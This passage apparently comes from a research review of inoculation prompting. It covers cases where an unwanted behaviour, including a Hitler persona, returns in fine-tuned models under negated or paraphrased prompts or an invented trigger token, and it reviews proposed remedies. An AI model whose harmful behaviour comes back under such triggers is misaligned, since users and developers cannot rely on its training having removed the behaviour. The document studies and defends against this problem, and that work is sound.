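Most of these studies test whether a model's behaviour has come to depend on one particular feature. They don't compare that feature with a competing one, so they can't show how system prompts, tags and topics rank in salience. Planted words and phrases do well in the pairwise comparisons after fine-tuning, but those comparisons don't include a system prompt.

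Some tests of inoculated models come closer to pitting a prompt's wording against its meaning. A fixed inoculation prompt always pairs the same wording with the same meaning, so a prompt with similar words and the opposite meaning works much like a conflict case. In the persona experiment, a prompt telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character still brought back the Hitler persona in a substantial share of answers. If the model had relied only on the instruction's meaning, this prompt should have kept the persona away.

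*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for an invented token that marks the context in which a model learned bad behaviour. Negating the sentence around the token often still produced the behaviour. Replacing the token with English synonyms did too, so the model wasn't simply matching a string. The behaviour seems to have depended more on the token's meaning than on the meaning of the sentence containing it. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

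The suppressed behaviour may instead return when the model's activations are similar to those under the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared activations just before the answer under various test prompts with those under the inoculation prompt. Prompts with more similar activations brought back more of the behaviour, and activation similarity was a better predictor of this than text similarity. A sentence and its negation could well have similar activations, which would explain why both bring the behaviour back. But activations at that position also reflect what the model is about to write, so part of the similarity may come from the returning behaviour itself.

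Nearly all of this evidence comes from instruction-tuned models, which have learned to treat a system prompt as an instruction. A pretrained model has only seen such text as part of documents, so a system prompt might come to control its behaviour less easily. Or it might do so just as easily, because any constant text can have this effect. The experiments with irrelevant sentences make the second possibility plausible, but they also used instruction-tuned models.

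One proposed remedy, from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), is to use the inoculation prompt only for training examples that contain the unwanted trait. The paper pairs the clean examples with a variety of other prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. The negations repeat the inoculation prompt's words but come with clean answers, so they contradict the rule that those words call for the trait. The paper reports that fewer prompts then bring back the trait, and that the model keeps the traits the developer wants.

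*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes an inoculated model and trains it to answer the same way when the inoculation prompt is present as it would without the prompt. The evaluation includes the original prompt, paraphrases and indirect requests for a persona. Testing only the original prompt would not be enough, because a model could learn to ignore that exact sentence and still misbehave after a slightly different one.
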